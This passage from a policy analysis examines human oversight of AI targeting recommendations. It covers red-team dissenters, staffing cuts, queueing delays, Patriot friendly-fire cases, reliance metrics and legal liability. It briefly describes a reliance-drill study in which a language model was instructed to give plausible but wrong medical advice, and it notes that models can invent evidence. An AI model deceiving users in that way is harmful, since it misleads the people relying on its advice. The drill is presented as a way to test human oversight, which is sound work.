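The dissenter can also report separately from the people whose work they criticise. Israel's Military Intelligence directorate set up a small department to write papers against its own main assessments after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. The directorate's analysts had seen the military build-up but interpreted it to fit their belief that Egypt was not ready for war. The department, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary"), can send its papers straight to the head of Military Intelligence and other senior decision-makers, so the analysts it criticises cannot soften or withhold them.

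In October 2023, Hamas surprised Israel again even though the department still existed. This one failure does not show how many mistakes the department has caught in fifty years, but having an official dissenter was not enough to prevent it. The department has days or weeks to challenge a broad assessment. A strike cell could copy the reporting line by sending the dissenter's form to a higher headquarters as well as to the approver, but the headquarters would usually read it too late to affect an urgent strike.

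### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. He attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

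The strike team believed that the car it was following was about to threaten the airport, according to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question such conclusions, especially in hurried self-defence strikes. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed the review. In Air Force Times' version of the story, published under the same title, Said imagines such a person telling the team that the activity on the screen might be hostile but "could also be very benign".

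That is a fair objection, but a team that is already convinced can easily dismiss it because it only offers another interpretation of the same video. The driver worked for an American aid organisation, which nobody could have learned by watching the car longer. A dissenter who could check the car or its stops against aid agencies' records in time would have had a better chance of stopping the strike.

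The recommendation comes from a review of one strike, and the full report is classified. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the findings as too narrow and notes that Said repeatedly warned against extrapolating from the review to other drone strikes. The team based its first judgement on intelligence reports, not a software label, though a label could start the same process.

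### The US civilian-harm plan and what remained of it in 2026

In August 2022, the Pentagon included red teaming in its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. Red teams were to help planners and operators "avoid mistaken target identifications". The plan's fifth objective dealt with misidentified targets and cognitive bias.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) found real progress up to February 2025. The Army had reopened a school for red teams and held its first course in autumn 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command had developed training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals. Some staff of the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme also acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

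Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the programme's staff, keeping one small office and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth cut the programme much further than the commanders had wanted. The table combines Defense One's figures with figures for the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's centre for training and research, from *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

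| | Staff before the cuts | Staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people, but it began the war with Iran with one. Senators and humanitarian groups have asked whether the cuts contributed to the Minab school strike. No published evidence settles the question, and even a full staff might not have examined that target.

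In May 2026, the inspector general reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by their deadline. The objective on misidentification and bias had gone from "partially complete" to "at risk", and the Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors. The Joint Staff had begun to explore training with a centre at the University at Albany, but it had never specified how certain an identification must be before a commander may strike. The Joint Staff replied that the plan did not require this, but without such a standard a dissenter cannot easily argue that the evidence is too weak.

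The law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre. In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. According to Defense One, Colby wrote that this would cover investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. The proposal would also let regional commands rebuild their own teams, which could bring back some challenge before a strike. At the end of August, the Pentagon was still exploring a partial restoration, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

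### Language models as dissenters

At five minutes per nomination, a unit that handles a thousand nominations a day would need more than 80 hours of work from human dissenters each day. A language model could draft the objections in seconds, without the career risk that a human dissenter might face.

In 2024, Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin tested the idea with groups that used AI advice to make decisions unrelated to targeting. A language model argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the AI. Participants generally did not report a much heavier workload.

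Nemeth's findings are a reason for caution about using a language model to argue against a strike, because everyone knows the model is objecting only because it was told to. Its value therefore depends on whether it can cite evidence and whether its mistakes differ from the targeting system's.

A dissenting model is unlikely to be completely independent of the targeting system. A unit that used Claude both inside Maven and as the dissenter might be asking a model to criticise its own suggestion. A model from another company would still repeat an error in a shared database, like the one at Minab. And a model given only the targeting system's description, "long tube under cover", cannot identify the tube as a bundle of poles. The unit should give the dissenting model the original images and separate records, and withhold the targeting system's label until the model has produced its own identification.

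Staff can use old cases in which the truth is known to measure the remaining overlap. If the model finds evidence against striking 3 of 20 civilian objects and 12 of 80 military ones, its objection rate is 15 percent for both, so its objections don't help distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Staff can also rerun the cases with the targeting system's label visible to the model and count how many valid objections disappear.

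Every objection should link to an image or record that a person can open, because a model can invent evidence as easily against a strike as for one. The approver should see the objections only after locking in their own assessment. If the model finds no objections, the display should show nothing, because "no evidence against this target" would be another recommendation to strike.

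## Counting the cost in time and staff

A dissenter, a second approver or a form to fill in adds minutes to the assessment of each target. If the unit does not provide those minutes, approvers will skip the step or rush it. The commander has to decide beforehand where the time will come from and which targets get it.

### Judging first against the clock

In the study of veterinary radiologists, the two groups' median times differed by only 13 seconds per image, but the radiologists were not under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that added time pressure. Online workers in the United States prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Simulated software recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior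 one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. The best answer scored 1 and the inferior one 0.5.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some had no time pressure, while others saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. "Poor advice" in the table means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

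| | No software | Advice first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle, no timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, with timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Average score, no timers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average score, with timers | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Followed poor advice, no timers | – | 41% | 36% |
| Followed poor advice, with timers | – | 59% | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people judged first or saw the advice first. With timers, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster and followed poor advice significantly more often, while average scores stayed about the same. Over 100 puzzles, people who judged first followed about 18 of the 40 poor recommendations, compared with 24 for the other group. They spent an extra 23 minutes in total, or about four minutes for each poor recommendation they avoided. A commander who looked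 only at speed and average accuracy would choose to show the advice first, but four minutes would be a short delay if the mistake avoided were a strike on an occupied house.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After a timed block, they stayed fast even without a timer. Approvers might likewise keep the habits of one frantic week in the quiet weeks that follow.

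In both experiments, people who often followed poor advice in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. A unit could therefore fit the workflow to the person. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who over-relied scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they judged first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely, so the unit would have to identify these people by checking approvers' answers to cases with known errors.

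This evidence is promising but thin. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves, so half counted as over-reliers however well the group did, and the comparison on hard puzzles probably rests on about two dozen people. Switching a person between workflows may also do harm. Without time pressure, people who saw the advice first on only some puzzles followed poor advice more often than people who saw it first on all of them. Giving each approver one fixed workflow seems safer.

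The experiments used logic puzzles with all the information on the screen, an explanation that was easy to check, and no consequences. An approver may have to request another image or call an analyst, and may skip that step if hurried. The experiments are good evidence that time pressure can change which workflow looks better, but a unit cannot use them to predict how many seconds judging first will add.

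### How 90 seconds can become 37 minutes

Suppose 12 targets an hour reach one approver at random times, and a review takes 3 minutes on average. The average target then waits 4.5 minutes for its review to start and gets a decision 7.5 minutes after it arrived. If a new form adds 90 seconds to each review, the average time from arrival to decision rises to 45 minutes.

The simplest model of a queue gives these figures. If λ targets arrive per hour and the approver can review μ per hour, the average total time in hours, which Mahmoud (2003) derives in his lecture notes, is

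T = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 3 minutes each, the approver can review 20 targets an hour, so T is 1/8 of an hour. At 4.5 minutes each, the approver can review 13.3, and T is 3/4 of an hour. Lecture notes from the Norwegian university NTNU give an equivalent form, which amounts to

T = review time / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the approver is busy. As ρ approaches 1, the delay grows without limit.

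Targets sometimes arrive in bunches, and the approver can clear a bunch only in spare time. With 3-minute reviews, the approver has 24 spare minutes an hour. Four targets arriving together take 12 minutes to review, so the backlog clears in about half an hour. With 4.5-minute reviews, the approver has only 6 spare minutes an hour, and the same four targets take 18 minutes. That backlog takes about three hours to clear, and another bunch will probably arrive before then.

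| Approvers and review time | Share of time busy | Average total time | Average number of targets waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 3 minutes | 60% | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 |
| One, 4 minutes | 80% | 20 minutes | 4 |
| One, 4.5 minutes | 90% | 45 minutes | 9 |
| One, 4.8 minutes | 96% | 2 hours | 24 |
| Two sharing one queue, 4.5 minutes | 45% each | 5.6 minutes | 1.1 |

For two approvers who share a queue, the formula becomes

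T = review time / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.45, this gives an average of 5.6 minutes, less than before anyone added the form. If each approver instead received six targets an hour on a separate list, the average would be 8.2 minutes, because one approver could be idle while the other had a backlog.

The second approver shortens the queue only if the two approvers divide the targets between them. If both must assess every target, each still has 12 to assess an hour, and the average wait for a decision rises to about an hour because each decision has to wait for the slower approver. A two-person check on this queue would need about four people, two in each role.

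Staffing one extra seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and illness. Each approver would be idle more than half the time, and a manager looking for savings will notice. But the idle time keeps the delay short, and approvers can use some of it to work through old cases with known answers.

### What the model leaves out

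The model assumes that targets arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the approver never tires. It also assumes many short reviews and a few very long ones. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses similar assumptions for remote supervisors of self-driving cars, and notes that they can be unrealistic because a task rarely takes no time at all.

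*Queueing Problems with Solutions* (Sztrik, 2021) gives a more general formula that allows for any spread of review times. If every review took the same time, the two averages would be 5.25 and 24.75 minutes instead of 7.5 and 45. The extra 90 seconds would still make the total nearly five times as long. These are long-run averages, so if an approver started with no backlog, the average would take many hours to reach 45 minutes. A short surge would therefore cause less delay.

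The most important assumption is that approvers keep to the same pace. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) notes that people's efficiency varies with arousal and fatigue. An approver with nine targets waiting will probably hurry, as Swaroop and colleagues' participants did when they worked against a timer. The queue then looks normal, but more approvals are wrong, much as accuracy fell on the simulated radar screen when people had more objects to identify. A unit should therefore log the time spent on each review as well as the wait, and treat falling review times as a sign of overload.

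Holding targets back from an approver can help control the backlog. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) models a worker, loosely inspired by human operators, whose speed depends on recent workload. It proves that a simple rule for when to release the next task keeps the queue from growing forever at the highest arrival rate any rule could handle. That supports giving an approver one file at a time, although the proof concerns queue length, not the quality of decisions.

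When a force has a planned list of targets and can choose when to begin, the form makes the review 50% longer but doesn't cause a growing backlog, because targets don't arrive at random. Reviewing 1,000 buildings takes 50 hours of work at 3 minutes each without the form, and 75 hours at 4.5 minutes each with it. Ten approvers would finish in seven and a half hours instead of five.

### Which targets deserve the time

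Take any proposed check, such as another drone pass. Four quantities determine whether it is worth the delay:

- *q*, the chance that the check stops a wrong strike
- *H*, the number of civilians that strike would kill
- *d*, the chance that the target escapes or attacks because of the delay
- *L*, the number of people who would then die

The check saves more lives than it costs if

q × H > d × L

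For the truck behind the market, suppose another pass has a 5 percent chance of stopping a wrong strike that would kill 12 people. The pass would then prevent 0.6 deaths on average. If the truck has a 20 percent chance of leaving first, and its escape would lead to two deaths on average, the delay would cause 0.4 expected deaths, so the drone should make the pass. If there is good evidence that the truck is about to fire on a town and kill 20 people, the expected deaths from the delay rise to 4, and the drone should not make the pass.

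The sooner the target will leave, the higher *d* is. If the force can find the target again tomorrow, *L* is close to zero because the decision to wait is reversible, unlike a strike that kills people. Approvers who run short of time should therefore postpone strikes that can wait rather than skip checks. Among strikes that cannot wait, they should use the remaining time on those where *q* × *H* is largest per minute of checking.

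The formula is a planning aid and does not replace the legal judgment about each strike. Its inputs are guesses, and a wrong label can distort them. A file that listed the Minab school as a military building would probably have shown few expected civilian deaths, so a unit that checked only strikes with high expected harm could have skipped it. Units should therefore check a recent image of every building, whatever the casualty estimate. A wrong label can also create false urgency. If a truck carrying market poles is labeled "launcher about to fire," waiting looks deadly but would endanger no one. A claim that there is no time to check therefore needs evidence other than the label.

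| | Planned strike on a building | Vehicle that may leave | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Hours or days | Minutes | Seconds to a few minutes |
| If the force waits | It can usually strike later | It may lose the target or suffer an attack | People may die |
| Where to spend effort | Recent images, a second person, a dissenter | One recorded judgment and one decisive check | Conditions for switching the system on |
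| If time runs out | Postpone | Hold fire unless separate evidence shows an imminent attack | Let the system fire within those conditions |

A bill that three House members introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Commanders have enough time and staff to do this for planned strikes, but the source would also have to be recent and independent, because the outdated database entry at Minab could have counted as a non-AI source.

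Vehicles are harder to assess. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes a survivor, Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

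A commander with troops 300 metres away had reason to fear an unknown vehicle and could not have spent an afternoon checking it. But even in a minute or two, somebody could have asked whether it had done anything a passing car would not do. The software's detection showed that a vehicle was there but gave no information about who was inside.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew.

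One was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the aircraft's transponder did not answer the battery's signal. The battery's crew fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

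A short pause would probably have saved two lives. But the system had wrongly labelled the target as a missile coming at the crew, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. Other people had made the decisive mistakes earlier. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The battery lacked the codes for one of the transponder signals that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

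Commanders then added a pause by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire before somebody took a second look. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The units were still in automatic mode, and one fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a Navy F-18. The safeguard failed because ending the pause also fired the weapon. On an approval screen, lifting a hold and consenting to the strike should be separate actions.

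Both losses also reflect how few of the objects in the sky were hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The two mistakes amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A commander considering automatic mode should therefore ask how many friendly aircraft will be flying as well as how often the system errs.

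Slowing every shot would have been dangerous too. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight time of one Iraqi missile as three to four minutes. They estimate that a missile that got through could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing leads to fewer deaths on average than holding fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 1 percent. An operator who accepts those numbers will fire at almost any doubtful track, however carefully they think. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery, so the same reasoning would not justify such loose firing criteria in the Tornado case.

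Where only seconds remain, judgment has to move earlier, into the conditions for switching the system on. The commander's written authorisation could specify:

- what the system may fire at, such as ballistic missiles from known launch areas
- where and for how long it may fire, with safe corridors for friendly aircraft
- what must be working, including transponder codes and the link to headquarters
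- what returns it to semi-automatic mode, such as a lost link or the end of the attack

The commander should record an estimate of what is in the sky before seeing any mode the software suggests. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing after the invasion likewise urged safe areas and recommended manual operation. Hawley accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs near-autonomous operation, because people could not keep up. He also warns that any automated system is in effect fully automatic if its crew is badly trained.

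Friendly fire remains a problem. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December. The F-16 investigation is still under way, so it is too early to say whether software or haste contributed.

### Who sets the tempo

Commanders can fairly object that people will die if a launcher fires while an approver is completing a form. Logs won't show that the delay caused those deaths. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains the advantage of acting faster than an enemy can respond, though it also calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous weapons. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting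 cycles among the things AI improves.

Supporters of the requirement can reply that armed forces partly choose their own tempo. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) takes its title from an Army general's description of a future war against a major power. Modirzadeh argues that some American military lawyers are reinterpreting the law of war to fit such a conflict, favouring speed and commanders' discretion over extensive protections for civilians. Her article supports the general point that institutions help set the pace they prepare for, but she does not measure approval times, so it cannot show that a particular strike could have waited.

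The Minab strike is more direct evidence. The United States chose when to begin the war and how many targets to strike on the first day, reportedly about 1,000. The school had stood behind its own fence for years and would still have been there the next day. Launchers scatter once the first bombs fall, so surprise is a good reason to strike them on the first day, but it is a poor reason to strike a building based on an old database entry.

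Software has also freed up time. If planning a strike once took hours and now takes minutes, adding ten minutes for judgment still leaves the process much faster than before. The force can use the saved time to check its targets or to strike more of them. Retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. Approvers who have no time to look at the evidence cannot keep AI in a supporting role.

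Mistakes can also slow operations. After the F-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

There is also no good evidence that faster targeting has protected civilians. Shabibi's analysis of early military AI in Somalia found no sign that the technology reduced harm. However, the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so the software's effect is hard to separate from other changes in the war.

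The objection about time is strongest when the enemy determines how quickly operators must act, as with an incoming missile or troops under fire. To check whether a strike is that urgent, the person proposing it can write down what would be lost by waiting a day. If they cannot name a loss, the approver has time to assess the target before seeing the machine's recommendation.

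## Testing whether operators judge for themselves and what the record proves

A judgment-first workflow records two answers, but approvers can fill in both without examining the target, even when they have time to do so. To find out whether approvers judge for themselves, a unit has to test them on cases whose answers it knows.

### Measuring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It adopts a definition under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

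Two rates describe this ability in approvers who answer first. The keep rate is the share of right first answers that an approver keeps when the recommendation is wrong. The adoption rate is the share of wrong first answers that an approver gives up when the recommendation is right. The radiologists in the first prostate study had a keep rate of 89 percent and an adoption rate of 27 percent. A unit needs both rates, because an approver who never changes an answer has a perfect keep rate and one who always follows the software has a perfect adoption rate.

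The keep rate can also rise while an approver gets worse, because it leaves out cases in which the first answer was already wrong. Suppose an approver takes equally hard tests in January and June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in the test | 20 | 20 |
| Right first answers in those cases | 15 | 5 |
| Right first answers kept | 14 | 5 |
| Keep rate | 93% | 100% |

By June the approver catches 5 of the software's errors instead of 14, so the unit should also track how often first answers are right.

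If the keep rate falls over several months while the adoption rate rises, approvers are deferring more to the machine. The reverse pattern suggests that they distrust it more. If both rates fall, approvers have become worse at telling good advice from bad, perhaps because they are overloaded or face a new kind of target. A software update can also change both rates, since the new version's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

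Such trends are hard to detect in small samples. An approver who kept 18 of 20 right answers one month and 16 of 20 the next may have been unlucky. A unit needs about 200 suitable cases before the change and 200 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the keep rate from 90 to 80 percent. It can collect that many every few months from all its approvers together, but not from each one.

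Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they give little idea of what rates to expect from experienced approvers. Most of the experiments also had people answer before they saw the advice. When approvers see the recommendation first, they have no initial answer to keep or change, so the unit has to compare decisions made with and without the recommendation.

### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing alone

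Commanders can most easily count how often approvers agree with the software. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement alone doesn't show whether people were right or how the advice influenced them. In this invented test of 200 cases, the software is right 180 times, and two approvers agree with it equally often:

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 180 | 176 | 162 |
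| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Agreement with the software | 90% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 82% |

Approver B could get these results by rejecting every tenth file without opening it. An agreement rate of 99 percent could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody checks its recommendations. A low rate doesn't prove independent judgment either, because an approver can also reject recommendations without thinking.

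### Warning signs in the log

The unit can't calculate the keep or adoption rate from the log of real shifts, because it often never learns what a target was. But some patterns in the log are a reason to look more closely at how an operator works.

One warning sign is an approver repeating the same reason word for word across many files. Some repetition is natural because launchers resemble each other, but it is suspicious when the same phrase describes objects that look different or mentions a feature that the video doesn't show. For example, a reviewer can take a sample of files in which the approver reported stabilising legs and check whether the legs are visible in the video.

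Review times that hardly vary also suggest that an approver isn't examining the files, because a person who examines them will take longer over the hard ones. If the screen enforces a 30-second wait and an approver consents after 31 seconds on file after file, that person is probably just waiting for the approval button to become available. Long times prove little, though, because an approver can leave a file open and do something else.

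An approver may also write a first judgment to match the recommendation they expect. In a queue where most nominations are launchers, an approver can write "launcher" every time and usually be right. Mixing in vehicles that the software did not flag exposes this habit, because the approver will label those "launcher" too.

The recommendation may also leak into the evidence through the framing or order of the files. Staff can test for this in simulation. They take 200 old cases, toss a coin to decide whether each hidden label reads "launcher" or "goods truck", and let the display treat that label as it would a real recommendation. If approvers write "launcher" in 60 percent of the cases with a hidden "launcher" label and 40 percent of the others, something on the screen is revealing the label.

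Commanders should not turn these signs into performance targets. Approvers would soon learn to vary their wording and linger over easy files.

### Reliance drills and false images in baggage

Staff can plant mistakes to create cases with known answers. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a test in which an investigator secretly adds a mistake to an AI system's advice. The user passes by noticing and rejecting the mistake. Hunter and colleagues compare the drill with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees.

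Before a drill, investigators choose an error to plant in the software's advice, one that is serious enough to matter but not obvious. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the planted error should be one that approvers usually avoid without the software. If approvers misidentify 15 percent of covered trucks unaided and 20 percent when the label is wrong, the wrong label accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points.

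Investigators can introduce errors into the advice by hand or instruct a language model to give wrong advice. When Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, it attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder and added a plausible explanation.

The organizers then weigh surprise against safety, run the drill, and check whether anyone acted on the false advice. They also debrief the participants, who may otherwise start rejecting good advice, become anxious about tricks, or turn to unmonitored AI tools. Participants who fail get a warning, and those who keep failing take a course. The drill is still a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues suggest experiments that could show whether it is worth doing.

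Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds a false image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Missing the false image does no harm because the object was never in the bag.

An approver who accepts a seeded error, by contrast, consents to an attack on something that is not a target. Hunter and colleagues would put safety ahead of surprise when decisions are hurried or irreversible, and would allow nuclear command drills only in a separate training environment. Strike approval is irreversible and often hurried, so seeded errors should normally be used in simulation.

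A unit that also wants to test approvers on real shifts needs a hard block on firing. The seeded file would carry a marker hidden from the approver, and the approval system would be unable to send a marked file to a weapon, whatever anyone clicked. Even then, a colleague might copy the false label into another system, or troops might react to it over the radio. The block could also fail, as the Patriot launchers' standby setting did in 2003.

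Blocking the weapon from firing also doesn't prevent harm when the seeded error makes a real launcher look like a goods truck, because the harm then comes from not firing. Errors of that kind should be used only in simulation. Approvers who know about the block may also mistake a doubtful real target for a test and approve it carelessly.

Wherever the test takes place, it must include plenty of right recommendations. Otherwise an approver could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything.

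### How many seeded errors are enough

If an approver misses a share *m* of seeded errors in the long run, the chance of missing none out of *n* is

(1 − m)ⁿ

An approver who misses 5 percent of errors has a 4.6 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of catching all 60 seeded errors. Statisticians usually accept a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so a clean record on 60 errors supports the claim that the miss rate is under about 5 percent. It does not support a much stronger claim, because an approver who misses 3 percent would still catch all 60 about one time in six.

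Seeded errors must be rare for approvers to behave as they do on duty. If one case in 50 contains a seeded error, including 60 errors requires 3,000 cases. At two minutes each, those cases would take one approver 100 hours.

| Seeded errors | Missed | Miss rate could still be as high as | Cases needed at one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 9.8% | 1,450 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 3,000 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 3,000 |
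| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | 14,950 |

Twenty approvers could share the 3,000 cases, but each would then see only three seeded errors. An approver who misses 30 percent of such errors still has about a one-in-three chance of catching all three, so the pooled result measures the unit's performance but can't reliably identify its weakest member. In simulation, staff could plant an error in every tenth case and finish after 600 cases, but this would teach approvers to expect errors.

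Even an approver with a miss rate of 5 percent would still accept 10 civilian objects if software nominated 1,000 objects and 200 of them were civilian. The rate also covers only the kind of mistake that staff planted. An approver who catches every mislabelled truck might still miss a database entry as outdated as the one for the Minab school.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist's first reading

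Even if judging first catches few extra errors, the recorded first judgment may affect whom people blame afterwards. The evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case. In the case, an AI system correctly flagged a patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

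The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions of the case. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 mock jurors (75 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (53 percent) did.

The experiment can't show whether jurors were impressed by the number of readings or by the radiologist reading the scan before seeing the AI's result, because the versions differed in both. It also doesn't show that the first reading made the radiologist more accurate. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that reading twice takes longer and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal protection.

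An earlier experiment by Bernstein's group, published in 2025, had 1,334 adults judge radiologists who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives the results for the brain-bleed case:

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
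| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Contradicting software that turned out to be right therefore made the radiologist look much worse. Reading the scan first seems to remove most of that effect, since 53 percent is close to the figure for a radiologist with no AI. The two figures come from separate samples, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

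Strike investigators are officers and lawyers, but professionals may judge much as laypeople do. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians and 2,560 American and German laypeople about a cancer patient harmed by a treatment. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three samples thought it less reasonable for the doctor to reject the advice than to accept it. On average, the physicians rated rejecting it 5.31 out of 7 and accepting it 6.03. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

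An approver who contradicts correct software could dismiss a correct "launcher" label on a launcher that then kills soldiers. A wrongful strike on civilians more often involves agreeing with software that was wrong. The closest medical comparison is the version in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, where agreeing with the AI brought the radiologist no extra blame. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether reading the scan first would help the radiologist in that case.

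These findings give approvers a reason to agree with the machine. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if a doctor disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". Recording the operator's first judgment could make honest disagreement safer. Commanders could also include the software's measured error rate in every strike file, because the mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rate.

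### Responsibility and blame

The jurors' leniency is also a reason for caution. They learned that the radiologist had read the scan first, but not whether that reading was careful. A force could adopt judgment-first forms to get the same protection from blame and never check whether its approvers catch more errors.

The form could also be used to blame the approver. Suppose an approver has 86 seconds to assess a building from a file that contains an outdated label, and writes "military". After the strike, the force can produce a signed, timed judgment made before the software recommended anything. On paper, the approver misjudged the building, but other people left the outdated label in the database and set the time limit. The form makes a stronger case against the approver than a click on "approve" would, even though it gave the approver no better chance of judging the building correctly.

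So a first judgment is fair evidence of the approver's responsibility only if the approver could realistically have reached another answer. The strike file has to contain enough for an outsider to check:

| Question for an investigator | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Could the approver have found the error? | Every image and report on the screen, with its date and origin |
| Was there time to look? | Arrival time, deadline, and the name of whoever set the deadline |
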